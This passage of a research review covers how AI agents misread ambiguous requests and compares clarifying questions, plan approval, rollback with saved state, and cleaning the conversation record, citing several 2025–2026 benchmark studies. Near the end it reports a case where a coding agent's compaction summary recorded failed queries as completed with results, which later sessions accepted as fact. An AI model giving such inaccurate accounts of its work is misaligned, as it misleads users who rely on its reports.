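Llama 3.1 missed few short reports because it asked about nearly every report, including 93% of the full ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with a prompt of medium strength, at 84%. These were easy cases because the short reports were obviously different from the full ones, whereas a phrase like "the last quarter" doesn't look incomplete.

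*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first interviewed a simulated client, with no limit on the interview's length, and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 tasks.

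Li and colleagues repeated the test with and without the interview for two of the weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 6% without the interview to 49% with it, and GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39%. With the complete requirements from the start, they reached 75% and 71%. Some of the gain from the interview probably has little to do with misreading. The original requests left out details such as how the tests would start the program, so an agent could build something sensible and still fail.

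The instructions also told agents to ask about such details. *SWE-Clar* therefore shows that current models benefit greatly from an interview, but not that they would notice an ambiguity unprompted. Even after the client had fully explained the initially hidden requirements, agents misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of them, depending on the model.

### Which questions are worth asking

If people will answer only a few questions, an agent needs to choose them well. To find out which missing information does the most harm, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different combinations of six kinds of information from bug reports and ran an agent on 700 of the edited reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

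The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors, to divide the loss among the six kinds of information. The method adds one kind of information to each possible combination of the others, measures how much the predicted chance of success changes, and averages the changes. Error messages and similar evidence scored highest, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. A description of the expected behaviour, which is closest to what the user wants, scored only 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend.

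The ranking may not apply outside bug repair. An error message often reveals what a bug report leaves out, but the revenue run produced no error. The researchers also say that people most often omit information that matters less, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. In the text, expected behaviour is the information most often missing, absent from 65% of reports. The accompanying table gives that figure for error information instead, which would mean that people most often omit what matters most.

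They then trained a small model of 8 billion parameters, called CLARITI, to write the questions. Its reward averaged four scores:

reward = ¼ × (not redundant + not generic + answerable + relevant)

The relevance score used the Shapley values. A set of questions had to reach a minimum on each score in turn, and if it missed one, it earned nothing for the later scores. This stopped the model from earning reward for questions that were easy to answer because the report had already answered them.

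| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report instead | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The 1.2-point lead is only three bugs out of 250. When CLARITI was trained without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, almost the same as asking nothing, so an agent gains very little by asking about things the user can't know. The employee in the revenue run could easily say which months she meant, but she probably couldn't say how the orders table handles duplicates.

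Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained an agent to judge whether a question would change the outcome. For example, if two flights belong to the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help choose a flight. Asking when they need to arrive might. Huang and colleagues define the value of question z at a point h in the conversation as

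g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the expected result if the agent asks and V is the expected result if it carries on as it normally would, including any questions it would ask later. To estimate the difference, they ran the agent several times from the same point, with and without the question, and compared the results. A small controller learned to predict the difference, and the agent was trained on the same runs. They kept updating the controller because a question can become more or less useful as the agent improves.

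With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, though in a few its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. On a travel task, it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative. On tasks with missing information, it obtained everything it needed in only 35% of cases.

The controller can choose only from a fixed list of things to ask about, so it cannot ask "which quarter?" unless someone has put that on the list. The users were also simulated. Training needs many runs from the same point in a conversation, which would be hard to arrange with real people.

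### Approving a plan first

In plan approval, the agent writes down what it intends to do, whether or not it has a question, and the user accepts or corrects the plan before the agent changes anything. Some coding tools have a mode for this, in which the agent can read files but not edit them until the user agrees.

The best numbers on plans come from Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), who tested agents on 20 long programming tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*. In one setting, which they call plan injection, they added a human-written plan to the agent's instructions before it started. The plan contained the key steps but no code. In a second setting, the agent worked without a plan but received test results and tried again. In a third, it could ask a person for guidance up to three times during the run.

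| Setting | GPT-5.3-Codex: tasks passed | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: tasks passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results and new attempts | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan at the start | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Human guidance during the run | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

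Feng and colleagues conclude that a correct plan at the start is far more efficient than letting the agent fix its errors. The pass rates differed by only one or two attempts out of 60 (20 tasks with three attempts each), but agents with a plan took well under half as long as those that kept retrying. These times don't include the work of writing the plan.

This is weaker evidence for plan approval than it looks. The people who wrote the plans gave the agent knowledge, whereas someone approving a plan only reacts to what the agent wrote. The requirements were also clear, because the researchers revised any ambiguous ones while building the tasks. *RealCLI* (2026) compares the two benchmarks and notes that *LongCLI-Bench* treats plans as a way to improve execution. *LongCLI-Bench* doesn't test whether a plan exposes a misunderstanding.

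In the revenue run, that would depend on the plan's wording. A plan to "calculate revenue by region for the last quarter" would repeat the employee's own words, so she would approve it and both sides would think they had agreed. A plan to "use orders from 1 January to 31 March" would give her a good chance of spotting the error. Similarly, the developer who asked for "the full pipeline" would have learned nothing from a plan to deploy the full pipeline, but a list of the components might have shown that the applications were missing.

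### When the agent sees nothing to ask about

The main objection to settling the meaning first is that an agent that confidently misreads a request has no reason to ask about it. The agent in the revenue run assumed the calendar quarter was meant, so better questions would not have helped it. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, developers had left something important open in fewer than half of the misread episodes, so the rest often had no obvious gap to ask about.

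One reply is that the agent should state its interpretation whether or not it is unsure. In *SWE-Clar*, the simulated client could confirm or correct interpretations that the agent proposed. To test understanding separately, Li and colleagues copied the agent's context after the interview into two runs, one that built the software and one that answered questions about the requirements. When a model answered a question wrongly, its software met that requirement 34% to 68% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it answered correctly. A short quiz before work starts could therefore flag many likely failures, even when the agent is confident, but someone has to know what to ask. Li and colleagues wrote their questions from the complete requirements. A user who thought to ask which months make up the last quarter would probably have specified them in the request.

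Another reply is to train on outcomes. CLEAT learns from cases in which asking a question led to a better result than carrying on, rather than relying on the agent's stated certainty, so in principle it could learn that reports about quarters often go wrong. That requires training tasks in which the obvious reading is wrong, and a list of possible questions that includes the right one.

An agent may also become less sure once it has looked around. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only what they couldn't find out themselves. They learned about as much as models that asked more questions immediately. Exploring first need not conflict with the case for asking early, because what matters is how much work depends on the answer, not how many steps have passed. On TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues found no wasted actions when the missing information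 arrived at 10% of the run, since agents spent those first actions on things like opening a browser. If the agent in the revenue run had opened the fiscal calendar table before writing down a period, it would have had a reason to ask.

None of this helps with requirements that the user hasn't yet thought of. In the freelance conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients often mentioned requirements that weren't in their first request. On average, 31% of these came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may have thought of some of the later ones only after seeing part of the work, and an agent couldn't have learned those by asking at step 1.

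## The view that agents should go ahead and be able to undo mistakes

An agent also can't ask at step 1 about a choice it doesn't yet know it will face. In the revenue run, the agent doesn't learn that some orders lack a region code until it queries the table. Supporters of rollback (returning a run to an earlier saved state) conclude that the agent should start from a sensible guess and go back if the guess is wrong.

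Agents can often recover from mistakes, as Rahman and colleagues found with software agents. If going back is easy, a wrong guess wastes some computing time, while a question takes up a person's attention. Rollback also avoids much of the work of fixing an early misreading. If the revenue run returns to step 3, everything built on the wrong period is discarded, so nobody has to work out which later steps depended on it.

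Continuing from a bad state seems to achieve little. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, varied the maximum number of steps an agent could take. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.0% of tasks with a limit of 40 steps and 41.7% with a limit of 100, but did not improve beyond that. GPT-5 solved 47.1% with a limit of 40 and did not improve with higher limits. *CodeTracer* suggests that agents committed to an early wrong hypothesis spend the extra steps on repeated exploration and trial edits, although the remaining tasks may simply have been too hard.

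### What a rollback restores

Deleting messages from an agent's context undoes "neither a file write nor an outbound request", as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts it. A rollback system therefore has to save the context and the environment together. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, write the saved state at step i as (sᵢ, hᵢ), where s is the environment and h is the history of the run up to that point. A rollback from step t to an earlier step r then looks like this:

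(sₜ, hₜ, M) → (sᵣ, hᵣ, M⁺)

M is a memory kept outside the saved states, so it stays in place when the environment and history go back to step r. M⁺ is M with lessons from the abandoned steps added.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents undo changes to files. It keeps a hidden version-control repository, separate from any repository the task involves, and records the working folder after every model call and tool call. To go back, it deletes files the agent has created since the restore point and restores those it has changed or deleted. It reads the earlier model outputs and tool results from a log instead of regenerating them, so a command that sent a request before the restore point doesn't send it again. The system doesn't save running processes. *Planarian* (2026) describes one that saves both processes and files.

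*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says that a complete rollback must also undo writes to persistent memory, such as an agent's long-term notes, and stop the harness from reloading abandoned turns. If the harness in the revenue run kept the agent's notes outside the saved folder, the agent could return to step 2 and then read "January to March" from the notes again.

### Who decides to go back, and how far

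In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to roll back. One tool shows it up to 80 earlier points with a summary of what happened after each, and another returns the run to the point it picks. The agent must write a note about what it has learned, and these notes accumulate across rollbacks.

Yu and colleagues divide the decision. The agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, approves or rejects it. The reviewer also inspects the run at intervals when the agent hasn't asked. At each inspection that lets the run continue, it sets an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next inspection comes after

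L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 brings the reviewer back after 5 steps and an urgency of 0 after 8.

If the reviewer approves a rollback, the model picks the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then compares short descriptions of the saved states in that stretch and chooses the latest one without the obstacle. An earlier state would throw away sound work, and a later one would lead to the same failure.

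The memory holds the task's objective, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and why the last attempt failed. It leaves out the agent's current position and possessions, since the rollback has changed them. The instructions also forbid sweeping conclusions such as "X does not exist anywhere", because a failed search shows only that the item wasn't in the places the agent looked.

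In one of the paper's cases, an agent in a simulated household had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It took a spray bottle from a cabinet and put that on the toilet instead, and the simulator accepted the action. The agent then asked for a rollback because the task had said soap bottle. The system returned the agent to the point before it took the spray bottle but kept the record of which cabinets it had searched. The agent went to the countertop, where it hadn't looked yet, and found the soap bottle.

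### What rollback gained in tests

Yu and colleagues tested their method on ALFWorld, a household simulation; ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments; and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. They compared it with a plain agent; Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with written reflections; GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback method; and two other methods that never came first on average.

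| Average success on the three benchmarks | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| Rollback with lessons | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

The new method beat the next best by 3 to 7 points. But GA-Rollback did worse than the plain agent with two of the three models, so being able to go back can do harm if the agent uses it badly. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task, and the new method about once. The paper also proves that the best policy with a free choice of restore points does at least as well as the best policy with a restricted choice. It acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee a real model will choose well.

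Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark, MettleBench, from 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one the work fails. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row.

| Success on MettleBench | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
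| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Roll back (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead over the best alternative was modest on the tasks where the continuing agent took the fewest steps, and much larger on the others. With GPT-5.4 mini, the lead over starting again was not statistically significant. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, against 78.7% for continuing, a difference of about four tasks. The researchers also tried to prevent mistakes with a small monitor model that blocked actions it classified as unsafe. With this monitor, GPT-5.4 solved only 34.1% of the MettleBench tasks, although a better monitor might block fewer harmless actions.

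One experiment started from 50 runs that had already failed. The researchers copied each failed state and gave it to two agents, one that could only continue and one that could also go back. The first recovered in 4 runs (8%) and the second in 15 (30%).

In one case with GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind did better because it could undo a mistake without losing earlier work. The task was to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files without changing six that were deliberately broken. Each agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. The agent that continued could not recreate them exactly. The agent that started again got the files back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the catalogue program ran, so it recovered the files and kept the repairs.

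Both papers also tested the restored environment and the lesson separately.

| What the system restores or keeps | Zhuang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on MettleBench | Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| The lesson, but not the environment | 43.9% | 70.5% |
| The environment, but not the lesson | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Both | 87.8% | 76.8% |

On MettleBench, a partial rollback did worse than no rollback. When the system restored the context but not the files, the agent's record no longer matched its folder, which probably explains the fall to 43.9%. On ScienceWorld, each half of the rollback helped a little, and the combination helped more. The combination also came first with the other two models that Yu and colleagues tested, but with Qwen3-14B it beat rollback alone by only 1.25 points, or about three tasks out of 271.

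### Finding where a failure began

A rollback is only useful if the system goes back far enough, so it matters how well models can find the origin of a failure. *CodeTracer* measured this on more than 3,000 runs by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. For each failed run, annotators started from the failing test and worked backward through the decisions that led to it until they reached steps without errors. On the runs that two people annotated, their agreement on the origin was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

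The system first converts the logs of different harnesses into a common list of steps, then arranges the steps as a tree. A step that only reads stays at the same level as the previous step, while a step that changes the code or the environment starts a new level below. Each step has a short summary, so the model can see which actions happened in the same state and open only those it needs. Finally, it identifies the stage responsible, the faulty steps and the evidence.

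With GPT-5, the system found 51% of the steps that annotators had marked as faulty, but only 45% of the steps it flagged were among them. The combined score, F1, was 48%, compared with 19% when the same model read the raw log. The other two models tested scored 46% and 47%, up from 16%. The tree accounted for the largest part of the improvement. On the hardest runs, F1 fell to about 40%. F1 covers all the faulty steps in a run, so it doesn't measure how often the system would find the best restore point.

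The researchers then tried what they call reflective replay. They reran each model on the tasks it had failed, with the diagnosis added to its prompt and the same budget as before, without returning it to a saved state. The pass rate rose for every model, but the paper shows the gains only in a chart.

It is also unclear whether the comparison was with a second attempt without a hint, which matters because a failed task sometimes succeeds on another try. When Zhuang and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task three times, the outcomes differed in a quarter of cases. Someone also has to know that a run failed before replaying it.

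### Which errors the gains come from

Most of the measured gains come from errors that give the agent a clear signal. On MettleBench, every rejected submission comes with a description of what is wrong. An agent that had misread a requirement could learn of it this way, but the paper doesn't count such cases. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on a value the agent could only guess, like the request for "the last quarter".

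In the household and science simulations, a failed action produces a reply such as "Nothing happens", so the agent learns that something failed but not why. GAIA is closer to the revenue run, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one until someone grades it. With each of the three models, the method of Yu and colleagues gained least over the plain agent on GAIA, at 4.0, 2.6 and 1.3 points. With the strongest model, Reflexion did better than rollback there. Yu and colleagues attribute Reflexion's lead partly to the limit of 24 steps, which left little room to try again after a rollback. The limit could also explain the small gains.

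*CodeTracer* labelled failures as problems with setup, dependencies, misplaced edits, wrong hypotheses, misinterpreted test results or loops. It has no label for a misread request, and its annotators traced errors back from failing tests, so the collection would miss any misreading that passed the tests. None of the three studies varied how ambiguous the request was. The clearest cases of an agent departing from the request are individual runs like the one with the soap bottle, which may have been a slip rather than a misreading.

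### Why the revenue run would not go back

Yu and colleagues instruct the agent to request a rollback when its actions repeat without progress, contradict earlier findings or "rest on an assumption you now believe is wrong". The revenue run meets none of these conditions because every result fits the agent's reading. In the soap bottle case, the agent could see its mistake because the request named a different object, but "the last quarter" can mean January to March, so rereading the request wouldn't reveal the mistake in the revenue run.

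A scheduled review would probably let the run continue too. The reviewer can see the employee's request, so it could notice the ambiguity. But its instructions are mostly about loops, actions without effect and plans that "provably cannot reach the goal". New observations count as progress under those instructions, and the revenue run produces them until the end.

Even if something sent the run back to step 3, the agent would read the same sentence again and probably choose the same months. The reviewer's instructions include a warning that rollback "cannot fix a belief", because the memory survives. The lesson would have to contain the right period, and nothing the agent has looked at gives that period.

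A wrong lesson can do lasting damage. In another household case, an agent had to put a clean cloth on the countertop. It picked up a hand towel and tried to wash it, but the simulator returned a message that nothing happened. It got the same message when it found a real cloth and tried to pick it up, because it was still holding the towel. The system stored as fact that the agent could not take the cloth. The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, but it picked up the towel again. It ran out of budget after nine rollbacks and 100 steps. Yu and colleagues blame the misleading memory and the failure to recognise that the agent's hand was full, but the agent also kept treating the towel as the thing to clean.

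Supporters of rollback can reply that the agent doesn't have to notice the mistake itself. A failing test, a monitor or the user can trigger the rollback, and in the MettleBench experiments the agent went back after an outside program had rejected its work. If the employee writes "Where is April?", the agent can return to step 3 with that information and redo the report. This is a good use of rollback, but it makes the error less work to correct, not more likely to be noticed. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on external validation to recognise that a run has stalled.

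The signal also has to be specific, or the agent may return to the wrong step. A misreading at step 3 leaves almost no earlier work to keep, so rolling back is nearly the same as starting again with notes. AgentRewind had an advantage over a restart in the image catalogue case because the error came late, after useful repairs. The revenue run would get little of that advantage, though the agent could reuse what it learned about the tables.

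### Actions outside the saved state

AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services, and Yu and colleagues point out that restoring a saved state doesn't retract an email. *Planarian* partly solves this problem by recording a compensating action for each change the agent makes to a remote service, then carrying out those actions during a rollback. For example, it could delete a database record the agent created. For an email, the compensating action is a second email, but the recipients may already have acted on the first.

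Another approach is to delay such actions. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, earlier work found that holding external actions in a buffer until they passed validation reduced irreversible mistakes. In the revenue run, a buffer could hold the summary at step 40 before it went to the regional managers. But a validator that only compared the summary with the agent's tables would release it, because the two match. If the employee noticed a few days later that April was missing, the agent could rebuild the report from step 3, but the managers might already have cut their budgets because of a weak January.

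## The view that agents should return to the original request with a cleaner record

Rolling back a run doesn't help much if the agent then repeats its guess. In the revenue run, the agent's mentions of January through March soon outnumber the employee's one sentence, so the model can easily treat its own guess as evidence.

Supporters of re-grounding want the agent to go back to the user's own words, not its notes on them, to decide what the task is. In the stronger version of this view, some of the agent's earlier output is also removed from the context. Re-grounding leaves the work itself in place, unlike a rollback, which restores files as well as context.

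The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which a model has all the information it needs but does much worse when its own earlier answers are also in the record.

### Models that get lost in a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One instruction was a school maths problem asking how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards supply the rate, the target and the melting. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

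GPT-4o-mini then played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The model under test could answer, ask a question or hedge, and it got no warning that the request was incomplete. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so a model could give several wrong answers and still succeed.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to software tools, solving maths problems, describing a table in a sentence and summarising about 20 documents. The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three conditions: with the original instruction, with one shard at a time, and with all the shards at once as a bulleted list. The list was a control for information lost in splitting the instruction. Models given the list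 scored about 95% as high as they did with the original, so the shards contained nearly everything they needed.

When the shards arrived one at a time, every model did worse on every task. The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, but a figure caption says 35%, and the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, or 28%. The drops for individual models in the main table average 39%, so that is probably the right figure.

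The researchers split the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten attempts at an instruction, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, rose by 112%. A model's best attempts were still fairly good, but its best and worst attempts at the same instruction were now about 50 points apart. Even with randomness set to zero, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of about 30 points, which the researchers attribute to small early differences that grow over later turns.

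They also found that models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not get worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A model can translate each sentence without revising the earlier ones, whereas a new fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer. Changing the quarter in the revenue run would also change every figure.

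The experiment tested conversations rather than agent runs. The models wrote queries and tool calls but got no results back, so they never saw an error message or a table that looked wrong. The simulated user supplied new facts but didn't object to wrong answers. Laban and colleagues think that real conversations go worse, partly because their simulated user always supplied all the information by the end. The experiment doesn't show whether agents with tools do better or worse.

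Newer models still have the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the tasks with the shards in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% with full instructions to 48.5% with shards, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 53.6%. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found substantial drops across model families when users also revised or redirected their requests. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared such conversations with single-turn versions of the same tasks and found losses that could persist or deepen as the conversation continued.

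### Repeating the request and removing the answers

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of reminding a model what the user had said. In Recap, the user restated every shard in one extra turn at the end. In Snowball, the user repeated all the earlier shards each time they added a new one.

| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
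| All shards at once, as a list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One shard at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One at a time, restated at the end (Recap) | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One at a time, repeated every turn (Snowball) | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Recap recovered about half of the loss. Its last turn contained the same information as the bulleted list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. The main difference is that Recap kept the earlier conversation in the record, including the model's own wrong answers. Recap also gave the model earlier chances to succeed, which should have been an advantage. This gap is the strongest argument for cleaning the record as well as repeating the request.

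The researchers call Recap unrealistic because nobody knows which turn of a conversation will be the last. An agent can usually identify when it is about to deliver its work, so it could reread the request then. In the revenue run, though, it would already have built 37 steps on the wrong months by then.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reply when they see less of their past output. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply in real conversations between people and chatbots, using different amounts of the history. GPT-5 then judged the replies against those written with the full history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping it in full. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly but did not make the replies less relevant. Deleting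 the whole history, including the user's messages, harmed the replies much more.

Part of the explanation is that people often change the subject. About 36% of the later messages made sense without any history. But the models' own replies also caused errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, which created a bug. The researchers call this kind of problem context pollution, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies as having it. The most common type was "intent override", in which the model follows an assumption or task structure from an earlier reply and misses the user's latest instruction.

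To check whether the length of the history caused the problems, the researchers took the 96 replies in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier answers with irrelevant text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 wrote the replies again, all 96 problems disappeared. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, and irrelevant text gives a model nothing plausible to copy. Still, the result suggests that the content of the earlier answers matters more than their length.

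An agent can't drop its history as easily as a chatbot can. Even in the chats, some messages made sense only with the history, such as "The second one is not working" after the model had given a list of references. In the revenue run, nearly everything the agent knows about the database comes from its own queries. Deleting the record of those queries would remove the wrong months, but also the list of duplicates and the rule for matching orders to regions. And if the files stayed, the agent could read "January to March" in a column heading and pick up the misreading again.

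### Whether the record or the guess is to blame

Liu and colleagues don't think that the main problem is unreliable models. They argue that people leave things out and that a model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. They split a model's chance of giving a response R after conversation C into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over the possible intents I

The first part is how well the model carries out a known intent, and the second is how well it infers the intent from the conversation. They argue that a larger model improves the first part but can't supply information the user left out, so it will only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

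This describes the revenue run well, since most people who say "the last quarter" without further context probably mean a calendar quarter. It explains the experiments less well. By the last turn, the user had revealed every shard, and models did well when they got the same shards in a list, so the difficulty was in using the information. Liu and colleagues also cite a performance loss of about 60% regardless of model size, but they seem to have misread the figure, because the models in the original results *kept* about 60% of their performance.

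Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that request. To teach the mediator how this user tends to phrase things, the researchers collected tasks that a model had failed in conversation but solved when given the full instruction. Another model compared the two versions of each task and wrote a short list of rules. The researchers used five examples per task and left those out of the test.

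| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.9% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| One shard at a time | 53.6% | 48.5% | 60.8% |
| One at a time, with the mediator | 73.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation scored 54.7% and a memory system that stored facts about the user scored 56.5%, both barely better than no help. The researchers conclude that remembering what the user said is different from understanding what they meant. But under one rule in their published sample, the mediator must use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. So the mediator also cleans the record, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from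 that. The rules also come from the same simulated user as the test, so a real person's habits would probably be harder to learn.

The mediator could help in the revenue run only if its history showed what the employee meant by "the last quarter". For example, if the employee had once rejected a calendar-quarter report and accepted one for February to April, a rule could record that. Without such a case, the mediator would probably pass on the phrase unchanged.

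### Repairing one interpretation

Cleaning the whole record also throws away the agent's correct conclusions. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a system called Loci that tries to find and remove only the wrong conclusion. Loci lists everything the user might want and records how the assistant interpreted each exchange, since each interpretation rules out some possibilities. When the user rejects a result, Loci works out which interpretation most likely ruled out what the user wanted.

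Suppose the revenue agent has interpreted the period as January to March and decided that the figures should exclude refunds. The employee rejects the report. There are three possible periods and two ways of treating refunds, so five of the six combinations remain. If each interpretation has a 90% chance of being right, a combination's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each interpretation it fits and by 0.1 for each one it contradicts.

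| What the employee may have wanted | Fits the period? | Fits the refund rule? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April, without refunds | No | Yes | 0.09 |
| Three months to 12 May, without refunds | No | Yes | 0.09 |
| January to March, with refunds | Yes | No | 0.09 |
| February to April, with refunds | No | No | 0.01 |
| Three months to 12 May, with refunds | No | No | 0.01 |

The weights add up to 0.29. The combinations that contradict the period add up to 0.20, so the chance that the period is wrong is 0.20 / 0.29, or 69%. For the refunds interpretation, it is 0.11 / 0.29, or 38%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both interpretations could be wrong. If the highest figure is above an upper threshold, Loci deletes that interpretation. If it is below a lower threshold, Loci keeps the record as it is. Between the two thresholds, Loci asks the user a clarifying question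 about one specific guess.

Morosini and colleagues tested this mainly in 20 Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B asking yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. After a first wrong guess, the assistant needed 46–79% fewer extra turns with Loci than with the best alternative, depending on the category. It averaged 8.1 extra turns with Loci, 20.2 when it checked its interpretations with the user, beginning with the most recent one, and 41.8 when it started over. Restarting took so many turns because it discarded many correct answers. In dialogues about bookings such as hotels, where there was less to ask again, restarting was the best alternative, taking 3.2 turns compared with 2.6 for Loci.

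The researchers also asked Llama to find its own mistakes. Loci needed 41% fewer turns than this self-diagnosis, possibly because the misunderstanding that caused the error also affected the diagnosis. Larger models may be better at diagnosing themselves.

Loci can't start a repair until the user has rejected something, and the right answer has to be on its list of possibilities. In the example, I put the firm's own quarter on the list, but the agent in the revenue run had never considered it. Morosini and colleagues suggest adding possibilities during the conversation but leave this to future work. They also assume that the user's wishes don't change.

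### Early notes that later readers trust

Agents also pick up guesses from each other's notes. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the care of a child who suddenly develops obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. GPT-4o agents played a neurologist, a psychiatrist, a rheumatologist and a paediatrician, and wrote notes in a shared medical record. Early notes strongly influenced later diagnoses, even when new evidence contradicted them. Hiding those notes from later agents reduced the effect.

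The paper reports that result in one sentence without figures, and the simulation covered one invented patient, so it only weakly supports cleaning the record. Moore and colleagues also found that agents changed their positions most reliably when a moderator or a prompt made them address a contradiction. This wouldn't have helped in the revenue run, because the record contained no contradiction.

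### When a summary turns a guess into a fact

Many harnesses already shorten the record through compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the run can continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that each later summary builds on the one before. Compaction removes much of the agent's old output, as supporters of a cleaner record want. But a model usually writes the summary, so the summary can keep the agent's guess and lose the user's words. If the harness compacted the revenue run at step 25 and the summary described the task as "revenue by region, January to March", rereading the context would not show the agent that the request was ambiguous.

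*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 11 July 2026, a script sending queries to an online service printed two results on the screen but timed out before saving them. The compaction summary recorded both queries as completed, with their results. A new session, running on a different model, treated this as fact, and so did a separate chat assistant when the user mentioned the results. When the user finally opened the output file, it contained only 11 failed attempts.

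The account is one user's report of one main incident, and the user doesn't explain how a script that stopped before saving left 11 entries in the file. The entries may have come from another attempt. The error was also a false result, not a misread request. But the same thing could happen to a guess about the request, because the summary didn't distinguish what the agent had confirmed from what it had only seen.

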